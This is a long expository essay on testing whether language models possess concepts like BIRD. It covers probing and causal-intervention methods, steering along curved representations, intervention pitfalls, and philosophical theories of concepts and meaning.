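| penguin | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.24, 0.1, 0.48) |
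| bat | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) |

The old probe can no longer separate these words, but a new one could, because the third number is now above 0.4 for both birds and 0.2 for the bat. A later layer could use the third number in the same way. The network would then still treat robins as birds, and it would fail the causal test because the removal was incomplete. Lovering and Pavlick reported their results after one round. Further rounds remove more of the concept, but each also removes a direction that other concepts may depend on. In the toy layer, three rounds would leave nothing.

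*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that two newer methods remove the target more precisely than INLP, which also makes random changes. Mean Projection, the simpler of the two, removes the direction between the two groups' averages. In the toy layer, it moves the robin to (0.67, 0.96, 0.1), the penguin to (0.24, 0.35, 0.3) and the bat to (0.45, 0.66, 0.2). The bat is then exactly halfway between the two birds, so no plane can have both birds on one side and the bat on the other.

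Nobody seems to have published a rerun of all four unit tests on a language model, but there has been a good deal of work on the tools. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared six methods on BERT. The task was again to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", and the researchers tried to change BERT's representation of whether the subject was singular or plural. Separate probes then measured completeness (how fully the change reached its goal) and selectivity (how little it affected the representation of the other noun). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the best results for four of the methods in the final layer:

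| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes the property) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (reverses the property) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (reverses the property, nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but moves each activation to the other side of the dividing plane instead of onto it. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before this change and was nearly always wrong after it. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

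Canby and colleagues think removing a concept works poorly because it produces activations that match no possible sentence. "Boy" can become "boys", but an English sentence can't have a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The probes that measured completeness had not been trained on such activations either, so errors in the probes may explain part of INLP's low score. This is a reason to replace BIRD with MAMMAL or FISH rather than remove it.

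AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable only in the last three of BERT's twelve layers. Nonlinear methods were more reliable in earlier layers, so a linear method that works near the output may not work in the middle. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to the much larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper's own method changed the target property completely and was more reliable than three others on nearly every set of test sentences.

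### An intervention on BIRD

A tester could now proceed as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token and a representation, such as a subspace that separates kinds of animal.
2. Write down which answers should change and which should stay the same.
3. Replace the representation's value with the value from another sentence, and let the network finish.
4. Measure both sets of answers, then repeat with random subspaces of the same size.

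If v is the activation for "robin", u is the activation for "bat" and P is the projection onto the subspace, the third step is

v′ = v − Pv + Pu

A bat is a useful choice because it resembles a robin in many ways besides being a different kind of animal. Here are two invented outcomes, as the probability that the model answers "yes":

| Question about the robin | Before | Should it change? | Outcome A | Outcome B |
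|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have feathers? | 98% | Yes | 8% | 52% |
| Does it feed its young milk? | 2% | Yes | 88% | 47% |
| Can it fly? | 97% | No | 95% | 55% |
| Is it smaller than a cat? | 96% | No | 94% | 50% |

We would expect outcome A if the model uses this representation to work out what robins are like. In outcome B, the intervention has simply damaged the model. A tester who asked only about feathers would see a large effect in both cases and might take outcome B as evidence for BIRD.

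### A concept that the prompt never mentions

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025; ICLR 2026) used this kind of replacement on puzzles with a hidden step. A prompt might read "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the right continuation is "Ottawa". Gemma-2-27B did well when given 20 examples. It might have mapped the city directly to the capital or identified the country first.

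To test whether two attention heads represent the country, the researchers used pairs of prompts that ask different questions. For example, one prompt asks for the capital of the country that contains Birmingham, and the other asks for the calling code of the country that contains EPFL, a Swiss university. They copied the output of the two heads from the second prompt into the first. If the heads represent the country, the model should now answer "Bern". This prediction is demanding because "Bern" isn't the right answer to either prompt.

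When the researchers copied from university-and-code prompts to city-and-capital prompts, the predicted capital entered the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and became its first choice more than 40% of the time. Before the change, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Copying had a much weaker effect when the prompt had only two examples, and also in a 2-billion-parameter version of the model. Other heads, mostly in later layers, represented whether the answer should be a capital or a code.

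This is some of the best evidence that a language model uses a concept as a step in reasoning. The same two heads were involved in answering different kinds of question, whereas function vectors cause behaviour but differ across formats. But in some tests the predicted answer came first in fewer than half the cases, or only slightly more than half, so other parts of the network must matter too. SWITZERLAND is also a concept of a single country, and a concept of a general kind, such as BIRD, might work differently. To test BIRD, one could take the heads' output from "dog, 4. ant, 6. robin," (number of legs) and insert it into "cow, fur. trout, scales. salmon," (body covering). If the heads represent the kind of animal, the model should answer "feathers".

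The study also trained very small networks on problems with a hidden number. In one problem, each example added the same unknown k to a number. The average activations for different values of k lay almost exactly on a straight line, and replacing an activation with a point partway along that line made the network add an intermediate value. This suggests that moving activations in a straight line works well when the representation is itself straight.

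### Following a curve

Many representations are curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations formed a curve.

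They then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. When they moved the activations in a straight line towards those for 700, the predictions reached 500 but spread far too widely. When they followed the curve, the mean shifted and the spread stayed much closer to 100. A tester who looked only at the mean would have counted both methods as successes. The paper shows the difference in plots but doesn't summarize the improvement in a single score.

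In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They fitted one curve through the model's average activation for each answer and another through the average probabilities it gave the seven days. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

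Straight lines cause trouble here because they can pass through points that no ordinary question would produce. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and isn't close to any day. In the experiment, moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. On a straight path, probability tended to jump between days that weren't next to each other. Wurgaft and colleagues scored how far the outputs along each path differed from the model's normal ones, and for days the score was 0.93 for straight lines and 0.34 for the curve. Across all four tasks, straight lines were on average 2.8 times worse.

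They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change naturally. In the test on days, these activations followed the original curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for a straight line. In the test on ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 against 0.24.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves reflect one underlying conceptual space. But they took the activations from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where much of the information is probably about the answer the model is about to give. The match may therefore reflect how the model prepares an answer more than its concept of a weekday. Repeating the experiment in earlier layers, and with questions whose answers are not names of days, would help separate these two explanations.

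### Side effects on neighbouring concepts

If concepts are regions in a space of qualities, as Gärdenfors proposed, pushing a model towards one concept should also bring it closer to that concept's neighbours. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short stories. After each sentence, Llama 3.1 8B rated from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening and disgusting the story was. The distances between the six emotions on a map made from these ratings closely matched those from human ratings of emotion words (a correlation of 0.93).

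They then steered the model by adding a vector for one emotion to its activations. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were on the map, the more steering towards one tended to raise the other, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.42 for story genres. These figures may overstate how well the map predicts side effects, because the reported significance level for genres suggests that the researchers included the effect of steering towards each concept on that concept itself, which is naturally large and at a distance of zero.

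A third set, made up of arbitrary concepts, had larger side effects than the emotions or genres. The theory doesn't obviously predict this, and some of the side effects may be ordinary damage from the intervention.

This work makes it harder to define a selective intervention. Someone who found a story sadder might reasonably find it angrier too, so the change in anger isn't necessarily an error. Likewise, pushing an activation towards BIRD ought to make the model more likely to mention nests. The tester should therefore list the related concepts in advance and say which way each should move. To check for damage, the tester should use clearly unrelated concepts, such as the day of the week in the story.

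### How interventions mislead

An intervention can produce the predicted answer by a route that the network never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example with two classes, which we can call birds and non-birds. Each activation (a, b, c, d) feeds three units:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
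- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

A unit outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network outputs "bird" if the three units' outputs add up to more than 0. The average bird minus the average non-bird is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to a non-bird should turn it into a bird.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bird (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
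| Second bird (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First non-bird (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second non-bird (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First non-bird plus the difference (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The answer changes to "bird", but only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every real bird. The experiment seems to confirm that the network uses this direction for BIRD, but it provides no evidence about how the network identifies birds. Moving the altered activation to the nearest point between the two real birds, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), brings the total back to 0, so the network doesn't classify even the average of its two birds as a bird.

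Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention pushed activations outside their natural range in real models. This isn't always harmful, since the difference may not affect later layers. But a change that looks harmless in one set of sentences can alter the model's answers in another, so the tester should vary the sentences.

It also helps to check how unusual each altered activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a Gaussian distribution to normal activations and flags any altered one whose distance from the centre, adjusted for the distribution's spread, is more than 2. That cutoff is reasonable for a single number but far too strict for a whole activation, because an ordinary activation with 4,096 numbers has a distance of about 64. A better cutoff would come from the distances of normal activations that the tester left out of the fit.

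Backup routes can cause the opposite error by hiding the effect of a concept that the network uses. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect, partly making up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. Suppose the main route for BIRD adds 3 points to the score for "feathers", and a backup adds 2.5 points only when the main route is inactive. Disabling the main route lowers the score by 0.5, while disabling both lowers it by 3. A tester who finds a small effect should look for parts of the network that became more active after the intervention, and disable those too. In a related problem, Bigelow and colleagues found that steering with a probe's direction at one layer did almost nothing because later layers corrected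 it, but steering at seven layers at once worked.

Stronger interventions are harder for the network to undo, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may also cause more collateral damage. A tester can handle this by trying many strengths. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats deleting a direction as one point on a scale of doses, and marks the doses at which activations stay within their natural range. For BIRD, the answers about feathers and milk should start to change at those doses, while the answers about flight and size stay the same. If all four change only at doses far outside that range, the tester has probably just damaged the model.

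## From test results to a verdict on concept possession

Suppose a tester has run all the tests on one model and has these invented results for BIRD:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 97 of 100 answers are real birds, from 38 species |
| Invariance | The representation is much the same across languages and question formats, but not between a zoo and a dinner plate |
| "And" | Nearly all new birds of prey fall in the overlap of BIRD and PREDATOR, and hardly any pigeons or sharks do |
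| "Not" | When the tester asks for an animal that isn't a bird, the model names a bird 4 times in 10 |
| Use | Replacing BIRD with MAMMAL inside the network changes the answers about feathers and milk, but not about flight or size |

An average of these results would mean little, because a high score on one test doesn't make up for a low score on another. Finding out why the model did badly on particular tests is more useful.

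The failure on "not" may have little to do with BIRD. To check, the tester can ask for animals that aren't fish and tools that aren't hammers. If the model often names fish and hammers anyway, the trouble is with "not". If it fails only with birds, something is probably wrong with its concept of a bird.

Millière and Buckner describe the general problem using cognitive science's distinction between performance (how well a system does on a task) and competence (the ability the task is meant to measure). A competent system can fail for an unrelated reason, such as a confusing question, and a system without the competence can succeed because the questions resemble its training text. The tester therefore has to question good results as well as bad ones, for example by comparing the 97% with the model's score on the unusual requests described earlier.

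"Partly invariant" is also ambiguous. Suppose the tester compares BIRD with a neutral version of itself in ten contexts and finds an average cosine of 0.8. The cosine might be about 0.8 every time, which suggests one representation that varies a little. Or it might be 1 in eight contexts and 0 in the other two, where the network may be using something else. The tester should look at the ten separate cosines before deciding between these interpretations.

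### The verdict of each theory

Even when the results are clear, the verdict depends on the theory of concepts:

| Theory | What matters most | Does the model have BIRD? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | "Not", which should be easy, since failing a single condition makes something a non-bird | Doubtful |
| Prototypes | Sampling, if typical birds come up more often | Yes |
| Exemplars | Sampling, if the model also classifies odd birds by their likeness to known ones | Probably |
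| Theory theory | Birds with misleading looks, which the tester didn't try | Unknown |
| Atomism | Whether the component that stays fixed is the one with the effects | Yes, if it is and it has the right link to birds |
| Conceptual role | Every test, since each covers some of BIRD's relations | In part |
| Regions in a space of qualities | Sampling and "and" | Yes |
| Concepts as abilities | Sorting birds and drawing the right inferences about them | In part |

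The model's failure on "not" causes most of the disagreement. It doesn't trouble a prototype theorist, because non-birds such as sharks, hammers and Tuesdays have no typical example, so nobody should expect a prototype of NOT BIRD. A definition theorist has more reason to worry, but if the model fails on "not" with every concept, that is little reason to deny that it has the concept BIRD in particular.

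Conceptual role theorists can say something similar. Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a symbol means AND only if it interacts in the right way with symbols such as TRUE and FALSE. By the same reasoning, this model seems to lack NOT. Its BIRD then lacks the relations that depend on NOT but still has those to EGG, NEST and ANIMAL.

A pluralist can accept several of these verdicts at once. Machery would drop the notion of a concept, so he would keep the test results but give no verdict. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar situation for understanding, which a model can have on some accounts but lack on those that require good internal representations.

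### Concepts as an interface

All the verdicts so far rest on the assumption that passing some set of tests would be enough to credit a model with concepts. Shea (2024) gives a reason to doubt this in *Concepts at the Interface*. He asks the reader to imagine a crab skiing in a graduation gown. Most people have never thought of such a thing, but they can picture it and work out what the crab does with its claws. They can combine CRAB and SKIING freely, much as they combine words. Each concept also calls up information from systems for seeing, moving and feeling, which fills in details that the words left out.

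For Shea, a concept is a label in working memory that connects abstract reasoning with specialised skills. He thinks this connection makes human thought special. Computers can reason abstractly, and many animals and neural networks have impressive specialised skills, but people use both together.

His account also helps with the invariance result. Like the earlier distinction between concepts and conceptions, it separates a label from the information that the label calls up. Only a small part of that information becomes active on any occasion, so BIRD can be the same concept at the zoo and at dinner even if different information is active each time.

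Sarah Fisher applies Shea's account to language models in *Distinctively Human*. A person deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door might imagine how it would look there and the sound of the bees. ChatGPT gives sensible advice on the same question, but Fisher concludes that it lacks the concept LAVENDER, "at least for now". Her reasons are that language models have no senses or means of movement, seem to have no long-term memory for facts about lavender, and process only linguistic form.

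The first reason no longer applies to all models. By 2026 the leading models accept images, and some models control robots. But Shea's account also requires sensory and motor information to reach a person's thinking directly, without first becoming sentences. If a language model writes "pick up the egg gently" and a separate program moves the robot's hand, the model's concept EGG is connected to an instruction rather than to a grip. If one network handles both the words and the movement, the connection may be direct, and the tester has to look inside the network to find out.

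An intervention could test this for BIRD. The tester would ask, in text alone, whether a heron with folded wings would fit through a letterbox. They would then find the part of the network that represents a bird's shape when the model processes photographs, and replace the representation of the heron's shape with that of a wren's. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the model uses visual information when it answers questions about birds. If nothing changes, it may be relying on facts it learned from text.

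Fisher's second reason is weaker. She thinks a model doesn't recall facts but produces likely sequences of words that happen to express them. But a trained network's weights store information, and models can retrieve a fact that nobody has mentioned and use it as a step. In the experiment with hidden countries, for instance, the model had to identify Switzerland from the name of a university. Still, the weights don't normally change during use. Some chatbots save notes for later conversations, but those notes are usually text, so they aren't the rich store Shea has in mind.

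The third reason rests on a confusion between what a network receives and what it builds. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. One move can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds a square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes that recovered the state of the squares from the network's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

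Those first probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed much of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes also worked, provided the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers changed a disc in the network's representation, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. So a network that receives only strings of symbols can build a model of the situation they describe. But Othello has just 64 squares and fixed rules, so this is weak evidence that networks build an equally rich model of birds.

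Fisher's argument still has some force against models that have only processed text, and against claims that any current model connects BIRD to feelings. But it better supports the claim that a model's concept differs from ours than the claim that the model has none. Shea doesn't treat the connection as a requirement. In a comment on *Distinctively Human*, Navneet Chopra distinguishes "thin" from "thick" concepts. Someone who grew up far from the coast has a thin concept of the sea, and a fisherman has a thick one. Chopra thinks language models understand nothing, but the distinction suggests the milder conclusion that a text-only model's BIRD is very thin.

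### The octopus and the coconut

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a related argument about reference, the relation between a word and the things it stands for. They imagined an octopus that listens in on two people's conversation and learns to use their words correctly. The octopus can talk about coconuts but can't pick one out when asked. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings.

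Piantadosi and Hill reply that most words don't get their meaning from reference. "Justice" has no obvious object to point at. Nobody is the king of San Francisco, yet people can reason about where he would live. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery, so we would still recognise stamps if a country made them out of glass or intelligent ants used scents. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

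This is why Piantadosi and Hill look for meaning in how a network's internal states relate to each other. A network can learn these relations from text because people used their own concepts to write it. They compare this with a 1980 physics result, in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a single series of measurements. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. It had never been given a zinc ion, but it often correctly arranged the parts of a protein around the place where one belongs.

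Patel and Pavlick tested this more directly and found that language models needed only a few examples to match the structure they had learned from text to the things the text describes. If the octopus is like these models, it might learn to find coconuts after seeing only a few objects with their names.

Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity, such as a model arranging words in roughly the same way people do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. A model could put ROBIN close to BIRD without treating "it's a robin" as a reason to believe "it's a bird". The tests of "and", "or" and "not" are therefore especially important for these theories, and the failure on "not" is more serious than a good similarity score would suggest.

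The theory may also require some contact with the world. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), even theories that explain meaning by inference need links from perception to language, such as seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat", and from language to action. Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not others. It surely matters for BIRD, so on their view a text-only model's BIRD is incomplete, and adding images would enrich it.

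Another reply to Bender and Koller is that a model may refer to birds without having encountered any. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that we can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy because we belong to a community that has long used those names. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that language models could inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. No test on activations can settle whether they do, because the answer depends on what makes something a member of a linguistic community.

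### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. They conclude that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing, however useful they are.

Their main example for the first premise uses the word "bat". Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention fixed its meaning even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

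Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that even an unambiguous word needs a speaker whose intentions connect it with one community's conventions. A string of letters has no meaning in itself, and different communities could use it in countless ways. In "There is something in the boot", for example, "boot" may mean footwear or part of a car, depending on whether the speaker is using Canadian or British English. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* applies this argument to "and" too, although many philosophers think simple rules of inference fix its meaning.

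Reference inherited from a community doesn't easily settle which meaning "bat" has when a model uses it. Thousands of writers in the training text use the word for the animal and thousands for the equipment, so deferring to all of them doesn't select either meaning, and something about the model or the conversation has to select one.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a language model's words come from structured internal states that represent a meaning, and that this is one ordinary sense of intending to say something. A tester could check this with the word "bat". Given a story about an animal flying indoors, the model writes that a bat is stuck in the window. The tester then replaces the component of the internal state that represents the animal with the one that represents the sports equipment, and lets the model continue. If it goes on to mention wood and a handle rather than wings, the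 internal state does at least part of what Sita's intention does.

Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a state isn't an intention to talk about bats unless it already refers to bats, and that a system trained only on text can't refer to them. Their argument would then depend on the octopus problem and be weaker for models that process images. (They also think the way models learn and process information rules out the right attitudes.) *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a more general doubt about identifying an intention by an internal state's role, since this also needs evidence from behaviour. The tester should therefore check that the state has the same effects in ordinary conversations.

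Even if the argument succeeds, it is about words, and a system might have concepts without meaningful words, as many researchers think some animals do. A model could have an internal concept BIRD that it uses to sort animals and to answer questions, even if the word "bird" in its output has meaning only for the reader.

### Concepts as the first tier of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think models have some kinds of understanding, which they arrange in three tiers. The first is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances of a thing through one internal representation. The second covers facts about the world, including facts that change, such as the state of an Othello board. The third is a grasp of principles, in which a network replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule, much as EQUATION uses a single formula to do what LOOK-UP does with a table. The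 concept BIRD belongs to the first tier, so a model could have it without grasping why birds lay eggs.

Their main example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, using a sparse autoencoder. It became active for photographs of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model generated responses identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

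Beckmann and Queloz take this last result as evidence that the model uses the representation to produce its answers. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range that real text produces, so the result shows that the direction can control the output, not that the model normally relies on it. The invented result for BIRD is stronger evidence, because the tester used a value from another sentence and checked which answers stayed the same.

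They also discuss whether a model can misapply a concept. If a direction becomes active for a bat, this could be an error about birds, or the direction could stand for both birds and bats. One answer, which they take from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, is that training gives internal states functions by keeping what helps the model succeed. If the direction's function is to track birds, responding to a bat is an error. This would also provide the link to birds that atomists require. But the first phase of training rewards correct predictions of text, so one could also say that the function is to predict the words people use about birds. The two functions differ where people often write falsely about birds, and it is hard to see how activations alone could show which one the direction has.

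According to Beckmann and Queloz, models differ from people mainly in using many mechanisms in parallel, including crude shortcuts alongside more sophisticated ones. Othello-GPT, for example, seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules were enough by then. A model might similarly use BIRD to answer questions about an unfamiliar species but rely on common phrases for robins. The tester should therefore repeat the intervention with both familiar birds and unfamiliar ones.

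It isn't clear how large this difference is. Pluralists think people also use several structures for one concept, and nobody has counted the mechanisms in either people or language models.

### Unnatural patterns and unstable features

Timothy Rogers gives more weight to the differences. In *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, he points out that scientists have long tested for concepts in animals, infants and people with brain injuries, and that they can use the same methods on AI systems. He suggests that the odd pattern of successes and failures in current models draws attention to features of human thought that earlier research mostly overlooked but that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

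Patterns of failure can be informative. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, typically lose the ability to tell a robin from a wren before the ability to tell a bird from a dog. A tester could damage a network in small steps and see whether its distinctions disappear in the same order.

An unfamiliar pattern is good evidence that a model's BIRD differs from ours. It may also be evidence that the model has no such concept, depending on which feature is missing. If the model could never apply BIRD to a new animal, most people would say it lacked the concept. The failure on "not" is less serious, because people have similar trouble, as in Hampton's desk lamp example.

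In July 2026 Chen Shani argued in *From Found to Designed* that the features researchers recover from language models "fall far short of human concepts". She uses a standard definition, on which a concept stays stable across encounters and individuals and combines systematically with other concepts. As evidence that the features are not stable, she cites the finding that only a fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random start. She also argues that nothing in the design of a language model requires features to combine by reusable rules.

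The first point counts more against the sparse autoencoder than against the model. The autoencoder is a separate network, so its features can change even when the language model stays the same. In one of the studies she cites, the features that reappeared were mostly the ones that matter to how the model works. A tester can deal with the problem by repeating the search for BIRD from several random starts, or by using a method with no random start, such as a difference of averages.

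The second point is true but doesn't settle whether a particular model has BIRD. A network can learn to combine concepts even if its design doesn't force it to, which is why testers try new combinations. Her definition is also demanding, since human concepts are only roughly stable too, as people's changing answers about bookends showed. Shani's criticism is more convincing as a warning to people who treat every labelled feature as a concept. She says the field still needs criteria for telling a concept that a model really encodes from a feature that merely correlates with a probe.

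### Goats on a bridge

Adrian de Wynter also asks for explicit criteria, but for a different reason. In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), he built a working neural network inside Age of Empires II, a 1999 strategy game. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1 (The Decoder, *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*). The network has three logic gates and learns only the operation "and", but de Wynter also proves that an idealised version of the game could run any computer program, including a language model.

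A language model's calculation could be carried out with Lego, or by the people of Greater Boston sending each other the steps by phone. The answers would be identical, yet few people would say that Boston felt fear because its residents had worked out a frightened-sounding reply. De Wynter argues that language models' behaviour fits many interpretations, so anyone who says they have a humanlike attribute has to say how to measure it. He doesn't claim that they lack such attributes.

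The tests meet much of this demand. The result "97 of 100 answers are real birds" means the same whether a chip or a herd of goats produced the answers. The tests inside the network would also work on the goats in principle, because the goats' positions would encode every activation. Given enough time, a tester could train a probe on those positions, replace BIRD with MAMMAL and get the same results. On most of the theories in the table, the system of goats would have BIRD if the original model did. That sounds odd, but less odd than saying that the system feels fear, because sorting animals into kinds doesn't obviously require any feeling. Anyone who still rejects the conclusion has to name a further requirement, such as Fisher's connection to the senses, and test for that as well.

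De Wynter also warns about circular experiments. If researchers assume that a model has an attribute and then interpret its behaviour in those terms, a positive result only repeats the assumption. With a negative result, they can't tell whether the assumption or the experiment was wrong. The Decoder reports that he examined 315 papers and found that 57% assumed humanlike traits from the start. Of the 47 that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded in favour of them. These figures are a good reason to check how easily each experiment could have produced a different result, though they don't show how many of the conclusions were wrong.

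Two of the controls described earlier, random categories and untrained networks, help check positive results. To check negative results, the tester needs a system that should pass, such as a small network built to sort animals by a known internal rule. If the same tests fail to detect that rule, the tests are at fault. If they detect it but find nothing in the language model, the negative result is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the concept.

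The criteria don't specify which theory of concepts to accept or how high a score has to be. A tester can still state a verdict that de Wynter could check, for example that the model has BIRD on the prototype theory, with a validity of at least 0.95 and more robins than penguins among its answers.

De Wynter ends with a version of Morgan's canon, a rule from nineteenth-century research on animals against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a simpler one will do. A memorised list of birds would explain the sampling result in the invented profile, but not why replacing one internal value changes the answers about feathers and milk without changing those about flight and size. The simplest explanation for that pattern may well be that the network represents what kind of animal it is dealing with.
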